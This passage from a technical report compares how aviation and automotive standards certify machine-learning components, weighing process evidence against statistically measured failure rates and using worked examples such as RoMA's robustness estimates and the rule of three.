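RoMA's estimates are also far too imprecise for the limit in Levy and Perl's example, an automatic braking system that may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. In a test on text with typing errors, RoMA's estimate was 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. That difference is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the limit. Even if every measured score were perfect, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for that precision at 99% confidence, which would take a thousand computers, each testing ten images a second, about seven million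 years.

The units do not match either, because the tools estimate a probability per image. At ten images a second, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image amounts to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ expected failures per hour. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept, without measured results, and leave full validation to future work.

Their first stage would be useful even without the second. An authority could publish a limit and ask for an exact binomial bound calculated from representative, independent demands. This calculation includes every failure and does not assume a normal distribution.

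### Process evidence or a measured failure rate?

The texts differ most in who chooses the acceptable failure rate and how much a test result can decide:

| Text | Who sets the rate | Main evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-7, Annex D | The standard, by level | Failure-free demands or hours | 2010 edition, advisory |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The carmaker | A safety argument with validation targets | Published |
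| EASA concept paper | The aircraft's safety assessment | Process records, a generalization bound, test results | Guidance, with formal rules proposed |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | The aircraft's safety assessment | Process records and verification results | Forthcoming in August |
| Levy and Perl | A public authority | A statistical robustness test | Academic proposal |

The traditional reason for relying on process evidence is that nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate the strictest failure rates. Annex D's figure for SIL 4, for example, is three billion hours. Process evidence also has a good record in aviation. Levy and Perl cite a 2011 paper for the claim that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, on which today's guidance is based.

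Learned components add a better reason to examine process records. Every statistical bound assumes correct labels, independent tests and a representative sample, and an assessor can check these assumptions only by examining how the developers collected and handled the data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) makes the related point that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. A test result is therefore worth little without the process records and cannot simply replace them.

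But process evidence cannot replace the measurement. The aviation record comes from software that engineers wrote to meet explicit requirements, and some of the old checks are not meaningful for neural networks. For example, testers of ordinary software measure which parts of the program their tests have exercised. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. One process can also produce models with very different error rates, as it did for the six speech recognition models that differed only in their random seed.

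Regulators do not always trust process evidence alone, even for conventional software. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA does not accept it as the only protection against a shared fault that disables all flight controls. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as program structure or the rate at which testers find defects, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

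The argument that testing is impossible is weakest at the levels where regulators now accept learned components. Aviation rules allow the minor failures associated with level D about once in 1,000 flight hours, and the major failures associated with level C at most about once in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating these rates takes 3,000 and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. With the component running in shadow mode, one aircraft can fly 3,000 hours in a year, and a hundred aircraft can fly 300,000. At these levels, regulators could reasonably require a measured upper bound on the failure rate, with its confidence level and the number of independent tests, in addition to the process records.
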